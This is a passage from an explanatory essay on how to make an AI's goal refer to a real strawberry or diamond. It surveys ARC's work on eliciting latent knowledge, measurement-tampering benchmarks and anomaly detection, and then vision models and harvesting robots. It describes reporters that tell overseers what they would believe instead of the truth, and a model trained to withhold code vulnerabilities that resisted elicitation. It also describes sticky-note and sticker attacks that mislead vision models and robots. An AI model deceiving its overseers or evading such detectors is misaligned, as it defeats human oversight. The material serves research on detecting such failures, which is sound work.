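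A person who learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, plus some electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this adjustment utility rebinding and says that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Rebinding can also raise questions that didn't come up under the old definition. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the most common kind of carbon, still counts as carbon.

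According to Arbital, the problem will probably arise long before an AI discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows about. A practical AI would think of an aeroplane as having wings when working on aerodynamics, and as atoms when working on chemistry. If an AI with a webcam started with one category for small red fruit and later replaced it with separate variables for variety, ripeness and water content, a goal that referred to the old category would no longer refer to anything.

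Arbital's main suggestion is to limit the AI to models that its programmers know how to search, written in a rich language of objects, causes and categories. The best model in that language might already include diamond as, say, category 803,844. A program could find that category by looking for things bound to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedral pattern, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. It could repeat the search whenever the model changed. If the search found several matches, the AI could ask its programmers which one they meant, though it would also need to find the programmers in the new model.

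A commenter on the article objected that the difficulty comes from using diamond as the example, because diamond is so simple that it tempts people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamond in it. Everyone agrees that this approach is hopeless for realistic goals. An AI that had learned from experience what a programmer is could presumably use the same ability to recognise programmers under a new theory of physics. The commenter still thought that getting an AI to care about things in the world was a real problem.

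The objection seems right about hand-written definitions, and a strawberry would be hard to define by hand anyway. But if a model learns the concept, we still have to find it inside the model. For large neural networks, not knowing how the concept is represented is probably the more pressing of Arbital's two problems.

### Asking the model what it knows

The designers might not have to search the model themselves if they could train it to answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose sensors and machinery protect a diamond. An AI operates the machinery. The AI's predictor takes the camera's recent images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted images look good to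 people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one whose predicted images look good might end with a fake diamond in the vault or a tampered camera.

In some sense, the predictor must contain information about when this happens. If a robber is going to put a photograph in front of the lens, the predictor can get the later images right only by taking the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train the reporter on easy scenes, where a weak AI had chosen the actions and they were sure what had happened, and hope that it also answered honestly about scenes they couldn't judge.

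Let *z* be the predictor's internal state, *v* the video, *a* the actions and *q* the question. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator gives the answer *T*(*z*, *q*), which is what the predictor's state implies about the diamond.
- The human simulator gives the answer *H*(*v*, *a*, *q*), which is what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

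Translation could be quite simple in principle. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The direct translator would find the points the diamond occupies and check which of those places contains them.

On the easy scenes, people's beliefs are correct, so *T* and the human simulator, *H*, give the same answers and fit the training data equally well. Any mistakes in the data would make *H* fit better, because it copies them, as with User2's labels. On the hard scenes, *H* is no use, because its answers are only what people would have thought anyway.

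To make training favour the direct translator, designers might reward reporters whose answers change when *z* changes or are hard to predict, since the human simulator ignores nearly everything in *z*. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a reporter that uses *z* as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider. Suppose a person who saw the predicted image would think there was a 2% chance the strawberry was plastic. In 1,000 scenes with a convincing plastic strawberry, the direct translator would answer "plastic" 1,000 times and the human simulator would never do so. The randomising reporter would answer "plastic" about 20 times, and would do the same if all 1,000 strawberries were real.

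These examples are artificial because Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case. A "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Methods that fail this test might still work on the networks people actually train.

### Finding a diamond in a network's activations

The measurement-tampering benchmarks of Roger and colleagues turn the SmartVault into an experiment. The aim was to rate real diamonds above fakes using a model that had learned only to predict measurements. Roger and colleagues also trained probes with the true answers, to see how well a detector could do if someone had labelled the fakes. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. It gives the probability

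*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are learned, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training the probe amounts to choosing a direction in the space of activations.

The probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect on the stories about an AI deceiving an auditor. The model evidently contained the information in a form a probe could read, so the difficulty was finding the right direction without the answers.

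The table compares the four datasets. The prediction score is the probability that the model rates a random positive measurement above a random negative one, so it measures how well the model predicted the sensors, not how well anyone detected fakes. In the text-editing dataset, the most contrived of the four, a language model edits a passage according to a list of conditions. The detector must distinguish cases where one particular condition was met from cases where other edits left the same traces.

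| Dataset | Parameters in the model | Score for predicting single measurements | Special techniques that beat the simple baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | 350 million | 0.97 | 4 of 4 |
| Stories about an auditor | 1.4 billion | 0.92 | 3 of 4 |
| Text editing | 7 billion | 0.84 | 2 of 4 |
| Correct and incorrect code | 2 billion | 0.77 | 0 of 4 |

More techniques worked on the datasets where the model predicted the measurements better. Four datasets are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that can't predict the sensor readings may not represent what the sensors measure.

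One technique erases a misleading direction before training the probe. In a simple example, only two activations matter. The first is 1 when all the sensors indicate a strawberry, and the second is 1 when there really is one. A real strawberry is (1, 1), a successful fake is (1, 0) and an empty pedestal is (0, 0).

Suppose also that 80% of the apparent strawberries in the untrusted data are real, which is the proportion of real diamonds among the apparent ones in the diamond programs. The average apparent strawberry is then (1, 0.8), while the average of the other cases is (0, 0) if all of those pedestals are empty. The technique erases the direction that runs from one average to the other. This leaves a single number, proportional to the second activation minus 0.8 times the first:

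- real strawberry: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2
- empty pedestal: 0
- fake: 0 − 0.8 = −0.8

The trusted data contain no fakes, so a probe trained on them learns only that higher numbers go with strawberries. It will still give fakes the lowest rating. The method is fragile when fakes are rare. If only 1% of the apparent strawberries were fakes, a real strawberry would score 0.01, and a little noise would hide the difference between it and an empty pedestal. This fits Roger and colleagues' results on the diamond programs, where the technique beat the others when fakes were common relative to real diamonds.

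Another technique learns to distinguish apparent diamonds in the trusted data from those in the untrusted data. It relies on fakes being stranger than unfamiliar real diamonds, which may not always be true. Roger and colleagues also suggest testing the detectors against an AI trained to evade them.

### Why two sensors agree

The Alignment Research Center approaches the problem by asking why the sensors agree. In its example, scientists watch the game of life through two sensors. Suppose sensors A and B each fire on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this happen on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often, and attribute it to gliders.

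A model that learns to predict the sensor readings, including the unexpected agreement, should contain gliders somewhere. In ARC's example, the model happens to fill a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and run the rules for 1,000 steps.

ARC then looks for an explanation of the model's predictions. By this it means a rough calculation that starts by treating everything as independent and adds corrections where that assumption fails. If every cell is independent, about 5% are alive after one step, and A and B have no connection at all. The correction for gliders has three parts:

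1. The five live cells of a glider appear at a given place with a probability of about 0.004%.
2. The cells in the glider's path are probably empty.
3. By the rules of the game, a glider on the right diagonal passes through A and reaches B 100 steps later.

The corrected calculation predicts that the pattern appears on about 0.004% of steps. That is less than half the observed rate but 40 times the rate expected by chance, and ARC says the calculation would be easy to improve.

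When B fires 100 steps after A, the scientists can now test whether a glider explains the pattern or something else does, by checking whether a glider appeared in the model's grid and had a clear path. A person could do this by eye for gliders, but ARC wants an automatic version that would also work for a network that has trillions of parameters and that nobody understands.

Other things can also cause the pattern, such as an "acorn", a small group of cells that grows and might happen to set off both sensors. An explanation that included acorns would cover them as well as gliders. ARC therefore has the scientists set a threshold, for example that an explanation must account for 99.9% of the connection between A and B in the training data. They reject a new case if any explanation that meets the threshold fails to cover it. If gliders account for 99.99% of the connection, an explanation without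 acorns meets the threshold, so the scientists reject cases caused by acorns. They would also reject a case caused by a machine built to convince them that they had seen a glider, as long as such machines were rare enough in the training data.

### False alarms

This test can also reject real gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing them. In the explanation from the training data, gliders form by chance when the grid is filled, which doesn't cover gliders from a gun. The scientists might be unable to add examples of guns to the data, because guns might appear only in worlds with AI systems that could also fool whoever was labelling the examples.

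ARC's proposed fix makes its idea of the latest common cause more precise. An explanation must now account for the connection between A and B in the training data, A firing in the new case, and B firing in the new case. The scientists reject the case if any such explanation fails to account for A and B firing *together*.

When a glider comes from a gun, an explanation of why B fired must say that a glider passed through A and met nothing on the way. An explanation of the training data must say that gliders like this make B fire 100 steps after A. Together, these statements already explain the pair of firings, wherever the glider came from. If two different gliders hit the two sensors, one can explain each firing separately without explaining the pair, so the test rejects the case. ARC admits that it isn't clear what a correlation in a single case means.

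A different kind of false alarm could affect every case. Suppose a strawberry arrives in a box with the serial number 40092. One possible explanation of the training data is that strawberries arrive in boxes with other numbers. This explanation covers almost all the data but not the new strawberry, so the rule would reject the strawberry. Since every strawberry has some rare property, the rule would reject them all.

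The serial number had no effect on how the strawberry reached the pedestal. ARC hopes to define explanations so that an assumption limits the cases they cover only if the reasoning uses it. Alternatively, the scientists could start with a single explanation and consider only its parts, so no one could add a condition about serial numbers.

### Which fruits pass the test?

ARC applies the method to strawberries by treating shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour as the sensors. These properties occur together far more often than they would by chance. An object counts as a strawberry if it has all of them and every explanation that accounts for 99.9999% of their correlation in the training data also covers this object.

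| Object | ARC's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit that a robot picks in a field | Strawberry | Its properties come from an ordinary strawberry plant |
| Imitation with the right look and flavour | Not a strawberry | Someone designed it to have those properties |
| Atomic copy | Not a strawberry | A copying machine put the properties together |
| Fruit from a plant with a synthesised genome | Not a strawberry | Sequencing and synthesis put the genes together |
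| Fruit that someone smashes and rebuilds | Not a strawberry, unless the smashed fruit still counted as one | The rebuilding restored its properties |

Most users would agree about the imitation and the fruit picked by a robot. If the training data included no strawberries picked by robots, whether the method accepted that fruit would depend on the fix for glider guns. ARC wants the method to handle much stranger deliveries, such as an AI running a military campaign to protect a convoy carrying the last surviving strawberry.

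Rejecting the fruit with the synthesised genome is harder to defend. It has the same genes as a strawberry, grows on a plant and tastes right, so Sally would eat it and a botanist would probably call it a strawberry. The method rejects it only because such fruits were rare in the training data. An explanation that meets the threshold can ignore about one millionth of the connection between the properties. If one strawberry in 10,000 had come from a synthesised genome, no explanation that met the threshold could have left synthesis out, and the method would have accepted the fruit as a strawberry.

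The method would also have to accept imitations if one apparent strawberry in 10,000 had been a fake good enough to pass every check. ARC notes its verdict on the imitation assumes that the checks are strict enough for very few fakes in the training data to pass. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million of the accepted fruits were fake, the users would have to examine about three million of them with a better test and find no fakes.

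ARC writes that rejecting the atomic copy looked like a bug at first but now seems exactly right. It argues that someone who asks an AI to move her from one place to another doesn't want it to kill her and make a perfect copy at the destination. This is convincing for people and also suits the users' pedestal, which is one particular object, but it is less convincing for strawberries, since any strawberry will do.

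As with conservative concepts, rejecting a good strawberry usually does little harm. It would do more harm if strawberries had died out and synthesising a genome was the only way to grow one, because the AI would then be rejecting fruit that the users wanted.

A tasteless poison raises the opposite problem. A poisoned strawberry would keep its shape, colour and flavour for the usual reasons, so the method would presumably accept it. The users could add "nobody who ate it fell ill" to the list of properties, but they would have to think of it.

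### Unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

The strawberry test is one use of a more general method, which ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described in November 2022. Let *f*(*x*) be a model's output for input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Let E[*f*] be its average over trusted cases. For a new case *x*\*, the goal is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the reasons that explain the variation among the trusted cases.

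Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. An oddly shaped strawberry is one, but the model may recognise it in the normal way. A robber who swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video leaves the picture unchanged. Normally, the picture stays the same because the cameras receive light from an arrangement of atoms that persists. That explanation no longer applies after the swap, even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom.

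ARC suggested several small tests for the method. In one, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in a simulated world, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot can push rocks around for 200 steps before a robber wakes up. Researchers would train a model to predict the readings, then try to tell whether the diamond had stayed in place or rocks of the right colour and weight had replaced it. ARC expected that training a classifier would solve such small cases, so the tests would mainly check whether the explanation-based method worked at all.

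*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) describes a related experiment on models trained to behave normally when a prompt involves "Alice" and abnormally when it involves "Bob". The researchers recorded the models' activations on trusted Alice prompts, then measured how well different anomaly scores separated Alice prompts from Bob prompts. In their offline setting, a detector can learn from earlier failures, while in the online setting it has to catch the first one. An offline detector might be good enough for the pedestal, where one plastic strawberry does little harm. The name in the prompt could make the experiment easier than the real problem, because nothing so obvious separates a good fake from a real strawberry.

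### Probes that need no labels

A probe trained on User2's labels could learn her mistakes along with everything else. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train one without labels. Their probe reads a language model's activations for a statement and for its negation, and gives them the probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. Training minimises

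(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises probabilities close to 0.5. If the probe gives both statements 0.5, the total penalty is 0.25, but if it gives them 0.95 and 0.05, the total penalty is 0.0025.

A probe can meet these conditions without tracking the truth. A person who believes that the object is a strawberry also rejects the statement that it isn't one, so a probe for User2's beliefs could score perfectly even if plastic strawberries always fooled her. The probe may find either the direct translator or the human simulator, because both satisfy the formula equally well.

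Still, it is encouraging that such probes find anything. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes results like these as evidence that a model often has relevant knowledge before its answers reliably express it. The paper proposes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it each time how good the oversight is. When the model is later used, it would be told to expect an ideal evaluator. For the pedestal, training might include a User2 who only glances at the object, one who cuts it open and one with a microscope. The model would then have to work out what a perfect User2 would say, but it might just learn to satisfy the one with the microscope.

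*MechELK* (2026) instead uses sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its tests include 817 questions that language models often answer with common falsehoods, and 1,200 factual questions for models trained to give wrong answers while still encoding the right ones. Researchers need to know the answers to score such tests, so even a perfect result would not show whether the method works on a fake that no person could detect.

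Newer tests are also harder. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that its makers trained to withhold information about vulnerabilities in code. It resisted the elicitation methods they tried, although its written reasoning showed signs of the withheld solution.

### ARC's work by 2026

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress on eliciting latent knowledge, or clearly understand why it was hard. By 2026, ARC was still working towards the same goal, but on a much more basic part of the problem. According to *ARC progress update* (2025), it had refocused on predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

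Sampling means running a network on many random inputs and averaging the results. An error of about ε takes around 1/ε² inputs, so an error of 0.01 takes 10,000. Sampling is nearly useless for very rare events. If a network accepts a certain kind of fake in one scene out of 100 million, a million random scenes will almost certainly not include such a scene.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports progress on networks with random weights. The method uses the weights to estimate, layer by layer, how the activations are distributed, without running the network. For a network with *n* units in each layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² and ARC's method takes time proportional to *n*/ε², so ARC's method is faster if the network is wide enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling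 with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases, it also estimated probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect, with an error of under 30%.

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it has no representation of a strawberry. Training creates finer patterns in the activations, but the method doesn't track these patterns. ARC thinks that extra "advice", updated at each step of training, could specify which patterns to track, but ARC doesn't yet have a way to produce this advice.

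Even a complete explanation of the network might not show people where the network represents the strawberry. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The aim is for an algorithm to use the explanation, so the designers might get a reliable check for strawberries without being able to locate that representation themselves.

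In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay, ARC's executive director describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which the director puts at less than even odds. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. According to the essay, ARC has recently spent little time on defining training goals by the causes of observations, the step that would make the goal an actual strawberry, because the main obstacle will probably be finding explanations at all.

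## What present vision systems and robots recognise, and where they fail

Engineers can build a system that finds strawberries in pictures without locating the concept "strawberry" inside its network, which nobody can yet do reliably in large networks. They train the network on images and words together and judge it by its outputs. Such systems work well enough to pick fruit on commercial farms, and their mistakes show what they classify as a strawberry in practice.

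### From a word to an outline

Many current systems build on CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. According to Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, its developers trained it on 400 million images from the web, each with its accompanying text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers *u*, and the other turns a text into a list *v*. Training raises the similarity

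cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

for images and texts that belong together, and lowers it for those that don't. A batch of 1,000 pairs provides 1,000 matches and 999,000 mismatches.

To classify a new picture, a user supplies some captions, such as "a photo of a strawberry" and "a photo of a tomato", and the program picks the one most similar to the picture. New categories need no retraining. But the program has to pick one of the captions, so it will probably classify a plastic strawberry as a strawberry unless someone adds a caption for plastic ones. People on the web also write "strawberry" under drawings and cake decorations, and the training treats those as correct matches.

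CLIP compares a whole picture with a text and doesn't show where the strawberry is. Meta's SAM 3, which Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, describe, takes a short phrase and outlines every object in the image that fits it. Earlier versions needed a click or a box for each object. *SAM* stands for "Segment Anything Model", and segmentation means marking the pixels that belong to an object. The model works roughly as follows:

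1. Two networks trained together, much like CLIP's, encode the image and the phrase.
2. A further network combines them, so that the description of each part of the image depends on the phrase.
3. A set of learned "queries" each propose one object, with an outline and a score for how well it fits the phrase.
4. A separate output estimates the probability that the image contains any such object.

The model multiplies each candidate's own score by the probability from the last step to get its final score. With a probability of 0.9, a candidate that scores 0.8 ends up at 0.72, which is above the cut-off of 0.5 that Carion and colleagues use in their tests. If the probability is only 0.4, even a candidate that scores 0.95 ends up at 0.38, and the model leaves it out. The designers separated the two estimates because recognising what is in a scene often requires looking at all of it, while drawing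 an outline requires local detail.

Users can also teach SAM 3 by drawing a box around a strawberry it missed or a tomato it wrongly included, and it then adjusts its answer for all similar objects in the image. Three boxes raised its score on the main benchmark by 21.6 points over the phrase alone. The boxes have to agree with the phrase. If someone types "fish" and then draws a box around just the tail, the model's behaviour is undefined, which is a practical version of the qua problem. Meta's *SAM 3.1*, a later update, tracks many objects through a video more efficiently but works from the same kind of phrase.

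### "Put the strawberry on the pedestal"

A household robot built from separate modules, like the one Iranmanesh and Liu tested in simulation, might handle an instruction to move a strawberry to a pedestal as follows. A program first extracts the object to move, "strawberry", and the destination, "pedestal". The robot drives around the room while a detector such as SAM 3 looks for both in the camera images. A depth sensor measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows, and the robot stores the detector's labels in a three-dimensional map. A planner then works through fixed stages: drive to the strawberry, grasp it, drive to the pedestal and let go.

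The goal of such a robot is to move whatever is labelled "strawberry" in its map. If the detector applies that label to a fridge magnet, the planner has no other information to correct the error, and the label can stay in the map after the magnet is out of sight. The detector will also outline every pedestal in view, so the robot needs another rule to find the one in front of the users' webcam.

A vision-language-action model replaces all these modules with one network, which takes in camera images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the robot's next movements. *HarvestFlex* (2026) describes three such models adapted to pick strawberries. Each was trained to imitate an operator who steered the robot for 3.71 hours while wearing a virtual-reality headset. The robot needs a command 30 times a second, but computing one can take hundreds of milliseconds, so the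 network outputs several movements at a time.

This design needs much less engineering, but it has no labelled map for users to inspect. If the robot reaches for a plastic strawberry, they can't easily tell whether the network mistook it for fruit or has learned to reach for anything red.

### How good is the recognition?

Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on images paired with phrases, many of which name something that isn't in the image. The model's score is the product of two measures, times 100. The first is how well its outlines match those that people drew. The second is how accurately it judged whether the thing was present, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

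SAM 3 scored 54.1, more than twice the best earlier system's score, while people scored 72.8. People scored well below 100 because they disagree about what a phrase covers and where an object ends. The gap was wider for food and drink, where SAM 3 scored 56.1 and people scored 78.3.

*SegAnyFruit* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to the pedestal case. It compares general systems with smaller models trained for the study on 9.66 million outlines of fruit. The test photographs came from farms that weren't in the training data. One set shows strawberries on a plantation, many of them small, unripe or partly hidden.

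An outline's score is the area it shares with the correct outline divided by the area the two cover together. If a strawberry fills a square 48 pixels wide and the model's outline is the same square shifted 8 pixels to the left, the score is 40/56, or about 0.71. The lenient measure in the table requires a score of at least 0.5. The strict measure averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and this outline would meet five of them.

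| Model | Strawberries, lenient | Strawberries, strict | Apples by day, strict | Apples at night, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI's general model) | 81.4 | 58.6 | 33.2 | 25.8 |
| SAM 3 | 83.6 | 66.3 | 60.1 | 35.4 |
| Most accurate fruit model | 90.0 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 48.4 |
| Smaller, faster fruit model | 88.8 | 70.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 |

On strawberries, GPT-6 Astra is about two points behind SAM 3 by the lenient score and nearly eight behind by the strict one. It seems to find most of the same strawberries but mark them less precisely. This matters for a robot that has to grip the fruit, but less for a program that only checks whether one is present.

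Wang and colleagues also had to decide what counts as one fruit. SAM 3 sometimes outlined a whole cluster as one object, or part of a fruit's surface as a separate one. For blackberries, they used a second model to keep the outlines of whole fruits and reject those of the tiny globes that make up each fruit. Confusing an object with its undetached parts, as in Quine's rabbit example, may be harmless for a pedestal, but it can make a count of blackberries wrong.

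### Named objects in unfamiliar rooms

Robots do less well when they also have to move what they recognise. In *OK-Robot* (2024), Peiqi Liu and colleagues tested a robot on nearly the pedestal task, picking up a named object and dropping it at a named place. They reported that it succeeded in 58.5% of attempts in ten real homes, and in 82% in tidier rooms.

Later tests have often used harder or different tasks, so their scores don't form a simple trend. The winning entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 50 long simulated household tasks, scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) examined leading models in simulation and found many mistakes that the usual success measures miss. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the pedestal may still get full marks for delivering the strawberry.

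*Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 57.5% and 59.6% on two tests of following spoken-style directions through simulated buildings the model hadn't seen. Success in these tests normally means stopping within three metres of the destination, and the robot doesn't have to move any objects. On the first test, the model came close enough at some point in 69% of runs, so in about one run in nine it reached the right place but failed to stop there.

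### Robots in strawberry fields

Strawberry-harvesting robots are the closest thing to the pedestal task in commercial use or development. They must find a real strawberry, judge whether it is ripe, grasp it and put it somewhere. According to *The Concept of the Constructional Solution of the Working Section*, a Japanese robot from 2002 took 11.3 seconds per fruit and succeeded 41.3% of the time. A later robot harvested up to 96.8% of strawberries that hung on their own, but only 53.6% to 59% of those in clusters.

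Open fields, where leaves cover much of the fruit, are harder for robots than greenhouses where strawberries hang from raised troughs. Washington State University's *Researchers design robot that can pick hidden strawberries* describes a harvester with a fan that blows the leaves aside. It picked 58% of the ripe fruit without the fan and 74% with it, but took 20 seconds per berry. ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan* reports that a human picker takes five or six seconds per berry, and that the robot's detector reached a mean average precision of 80.5%, a score that combines how many strawberries a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

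*HarvestFlex* tested three models on a robot in a commercial greenhouse in Beijing, in sunny and overcast weather. The robot was instructed to pick all ripe strawberries and put them in the tray. The best model, π0.5, succeeded in 74% of 50 trials and took 32.6 seconds per pick. A conventional robot with separate modules succeeded in 89% and took 8.3 seconds.

The model succeeded in 10% of trials with one fixed camera, 42% with two, and 74% with a third camera on the robot's wrist. It succeeded less often than the conventional robot, mainly because of problems in the last few centimetres, where the gripper hid the fruit from view or the strawberry turned without coming off its stalk. Finding the strawberry was a smaller problem.

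*HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) shows the difference between finding and picking fruit even more clearly. On a mock fruit tree, its method picked 88% of the fruit it attempted. Four other methods reached the selected fruit in 76% to 84% of attempts but picked none. A robot's overall success rate can therefore be a poor measure of how well it recognises strawberries.

Errors about ripeness are closer to a mistaken concept. *Biologically inspired robotic perception-action for soft fruit harvesting in vertical growing environments* describes a robot that worked in an English greenhouse in 2020 and 2021 and couldn't distinguish ripe strawberries from nearly ripe ones, which were already more than 90% red. *A Novel Public Dataset for Strawberry (Fragaria x ananassa) Ripeness Detection* (2026) notes that growers' judgements of ripeness by eye are subjective and depend on experience. Some of the labels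 that a robot learns from may therefore record one grower's opinion.

Robots also need to detect their own failures. The conventional robot in the *HarvestFlex* comparison often made the movements for putting a strawberry in the tray when the fruit was still on the plant. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) describes a robot with a small camera for detecting such errors. The robot recognised about 90% of cases in which its gripper had closed on nothing or on an unripe strawberry.

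### Backgrounds and lighting

A recognition system can rely on whatever usually accompanies an object, such as green leaves around a strawberry. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Kai Xiao and colleagues tested for it in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Image classifiers could often guess the category from the background alone. When the researchers chose the most misleading background for each object, models misclassified up to 87.5% of the objects they otherwise classified correctly.

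More accurate models tended to depend less on the background, so general progress has reduced this problem. But the apple results in the table suggest that current systems are still sensitive to the conditions in which a photograph is taken. SAM 3's strict score was 24.7 points lower for apples photographed at night under artificial light than for apples photographed in daylight, while the smaller fruit model scored about the same on both. The two sets came from different orchards, so lighting may not explain the whole drop.

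A pedestal is an unusual place for a strawberry. A system that has mostly seen strawberries on plants, in punnets and on cakes might miss one standing alone on white marble, or might need less evidence to identify a strawberry in a punnet than anywhere else.

### When a label overrides the object

Systems that learn from images and text also learn to read, and the words in a picture can influence their answers more than the object next to them. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 scenes in which a sticky note with an unrelated word lay beside an object, such as a note that said "taxi" beside a clock. They then covered the writing in a copy of each photograph and compared how often models chose the object over the word in the two versions.

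The notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 CLIP-type models. One version of CLIP fell from 99.2% to 33.9%. Models that answer in full sentences have the same weakness, though those built on larger language models generally lost less accuracy. LLaVA-Llama3, a small model, fell from 98.1% to 39.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.3% to 91.1%. GPT-4o fell from 99.5% to 96.8%, which means about 37 wrong answers instead of 6.

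Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are old, and their successors may well make fewer such mistakes. But robots often use a smaller vision network, for speed or because their designers built on an existing one. Iranmanesh and Liu used CLIP in their simulated household robot and placed stickers with the name of the wanted object around the room. The stickers misled the robot in 67.8% of 59 runs. They chose runs in which they could attribute the error to the sticker, so the figure doesn't estimate how often stickers would mislead a robot in ordinary homes.

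Westerhoff and colleagues designed their notes to mislead, but ordinary labels in a kitchen can also mislead an AI. The word "strawberry" appears on jam jars, yoghurt pots and empty punnets, so an AI that relies on the text could fetch a jar of jam for the pedestal instead of a strawberry.

### Strawberries that aren't there

A system may also report an object that is absent from the picture. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Yifan Li and colleagues asked models whether pictures contained certain objects. The models wrongly answered yes more often when the absent object was one that often appears with something in the picture than when it was chosen at random. Such a model might report strawberries in a picture of a bowl of cream.

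SAM 3 still has this problem, though to a lesser degree. It scored 0.82 for judging whether the named thing is present, compared with 0.94 for people. For food and drink, the scores were 0.81 and 0.96. If half the images contained the named food, and misses and false alarms were equally common, SAM 3 would be wrong on about 9.5% of images and people on about 2%.

Training on difficult negative examples greatly improves a model's ability to judge whether an object is present. Carion and colleagues collected phrases for things that weren't in an image but that an earlier version of SAM 3 had outlined anyway. In a smaller experiment, training with 30 such phrases per image raised the score for judging presence from 0.44 to 0.68. Having other AI models check the answers raised the overall score for food and drink from 56.1 to 68.0. Both remedies depend on a person or another model correctly judging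 that the object is absent, so they would do little for a replica that the checker also mistakes for the real object.

### Real fruit and replicas

For most uses of image recognition, accepting a replica isn't an error. Carion and colleagues tested SAM 3 on a collection that includes sketches, cartoons and paintings, where it scored 55.7, compared with 56.4 on ordinary photographs. They count this as a strength, and someone searching a photo library for strawberries would probably agree. But a good detector has therefore learned to find the strawberry in a painting of one, and the users don't want a painted strawberry on their pedestal.

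Robotics researchers also use replicas in place of real fruit. In the *HarvestPoint-ACT* test, an attempt succeeded if the robot detached an artificial fruit and dropped it into a bin. The only drawback the paper mentions is that artificial fruit can't show bruises. In *Fruit-stem structural visual perception for picking point localization in strawberry harvesting robots*, a simulated harvest succeeded in 56 of 60 attempts, and some of the failures occurred because the artificial stems were thinner and less regular than real ones. Although this difference caused errors, the detector wasn't supposed to report whether the fruit or stems were real.

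None of these tests gives a system credit for declining to label a replica as a strawberry, so a high score is no evidence that it would. If prompted for a "plastic strawberry", SAM 3 might pick out a replica with a visible seam or an odd shine, but it has to give the same answer for a replica and a real strawberry that look the same in the image.

### What a camera can't show

The same limit applies to any property of a real strawberry that doesn't change how it looks. A fruit can be sour, hollow or poisoned and still reflect light in the usual way. Growers have long tested sweetness by crushing a few strawberries and measuring the sugar in the juice, but they still can't be certain how sweet the ones they sell are.

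A sensor can estimate a strawberry's sweetness from the near-infrared light that comes back from it, because chemical bonds in sugar and water absorb this invisible light at characteristic wavelengths. *Robotic Arm-Based Spectral Sensing for Strawberry Positioning and Non-Destructive Sweetness Measurement* (Yang, 2026) describes a robot arm that looks for a strawberry and moves such a sensor to the right distance from it. The robot detected the strawberry in 40 of 42 trials, reached it in all 40, and completed the whole task in 37. Most of the failures came from the sweetness measurement, often because the sensor couldn't get a usable reading from the surface.

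A similar system for Granny Smith apples estimated sugar with a typical error of 0.57 degrees Brix, or roughly 0.57 grams of sugar per 100 grams of juice, which is accurate enough to tell a sweet fruit from a sour one. In a 20-gram strawberry, the same error would be about 110 milligrams of sugar. Less than a tenth of a milligram of botulinum toxin can kill an adult, so a sensor of this type could not realistically detect the toxin.

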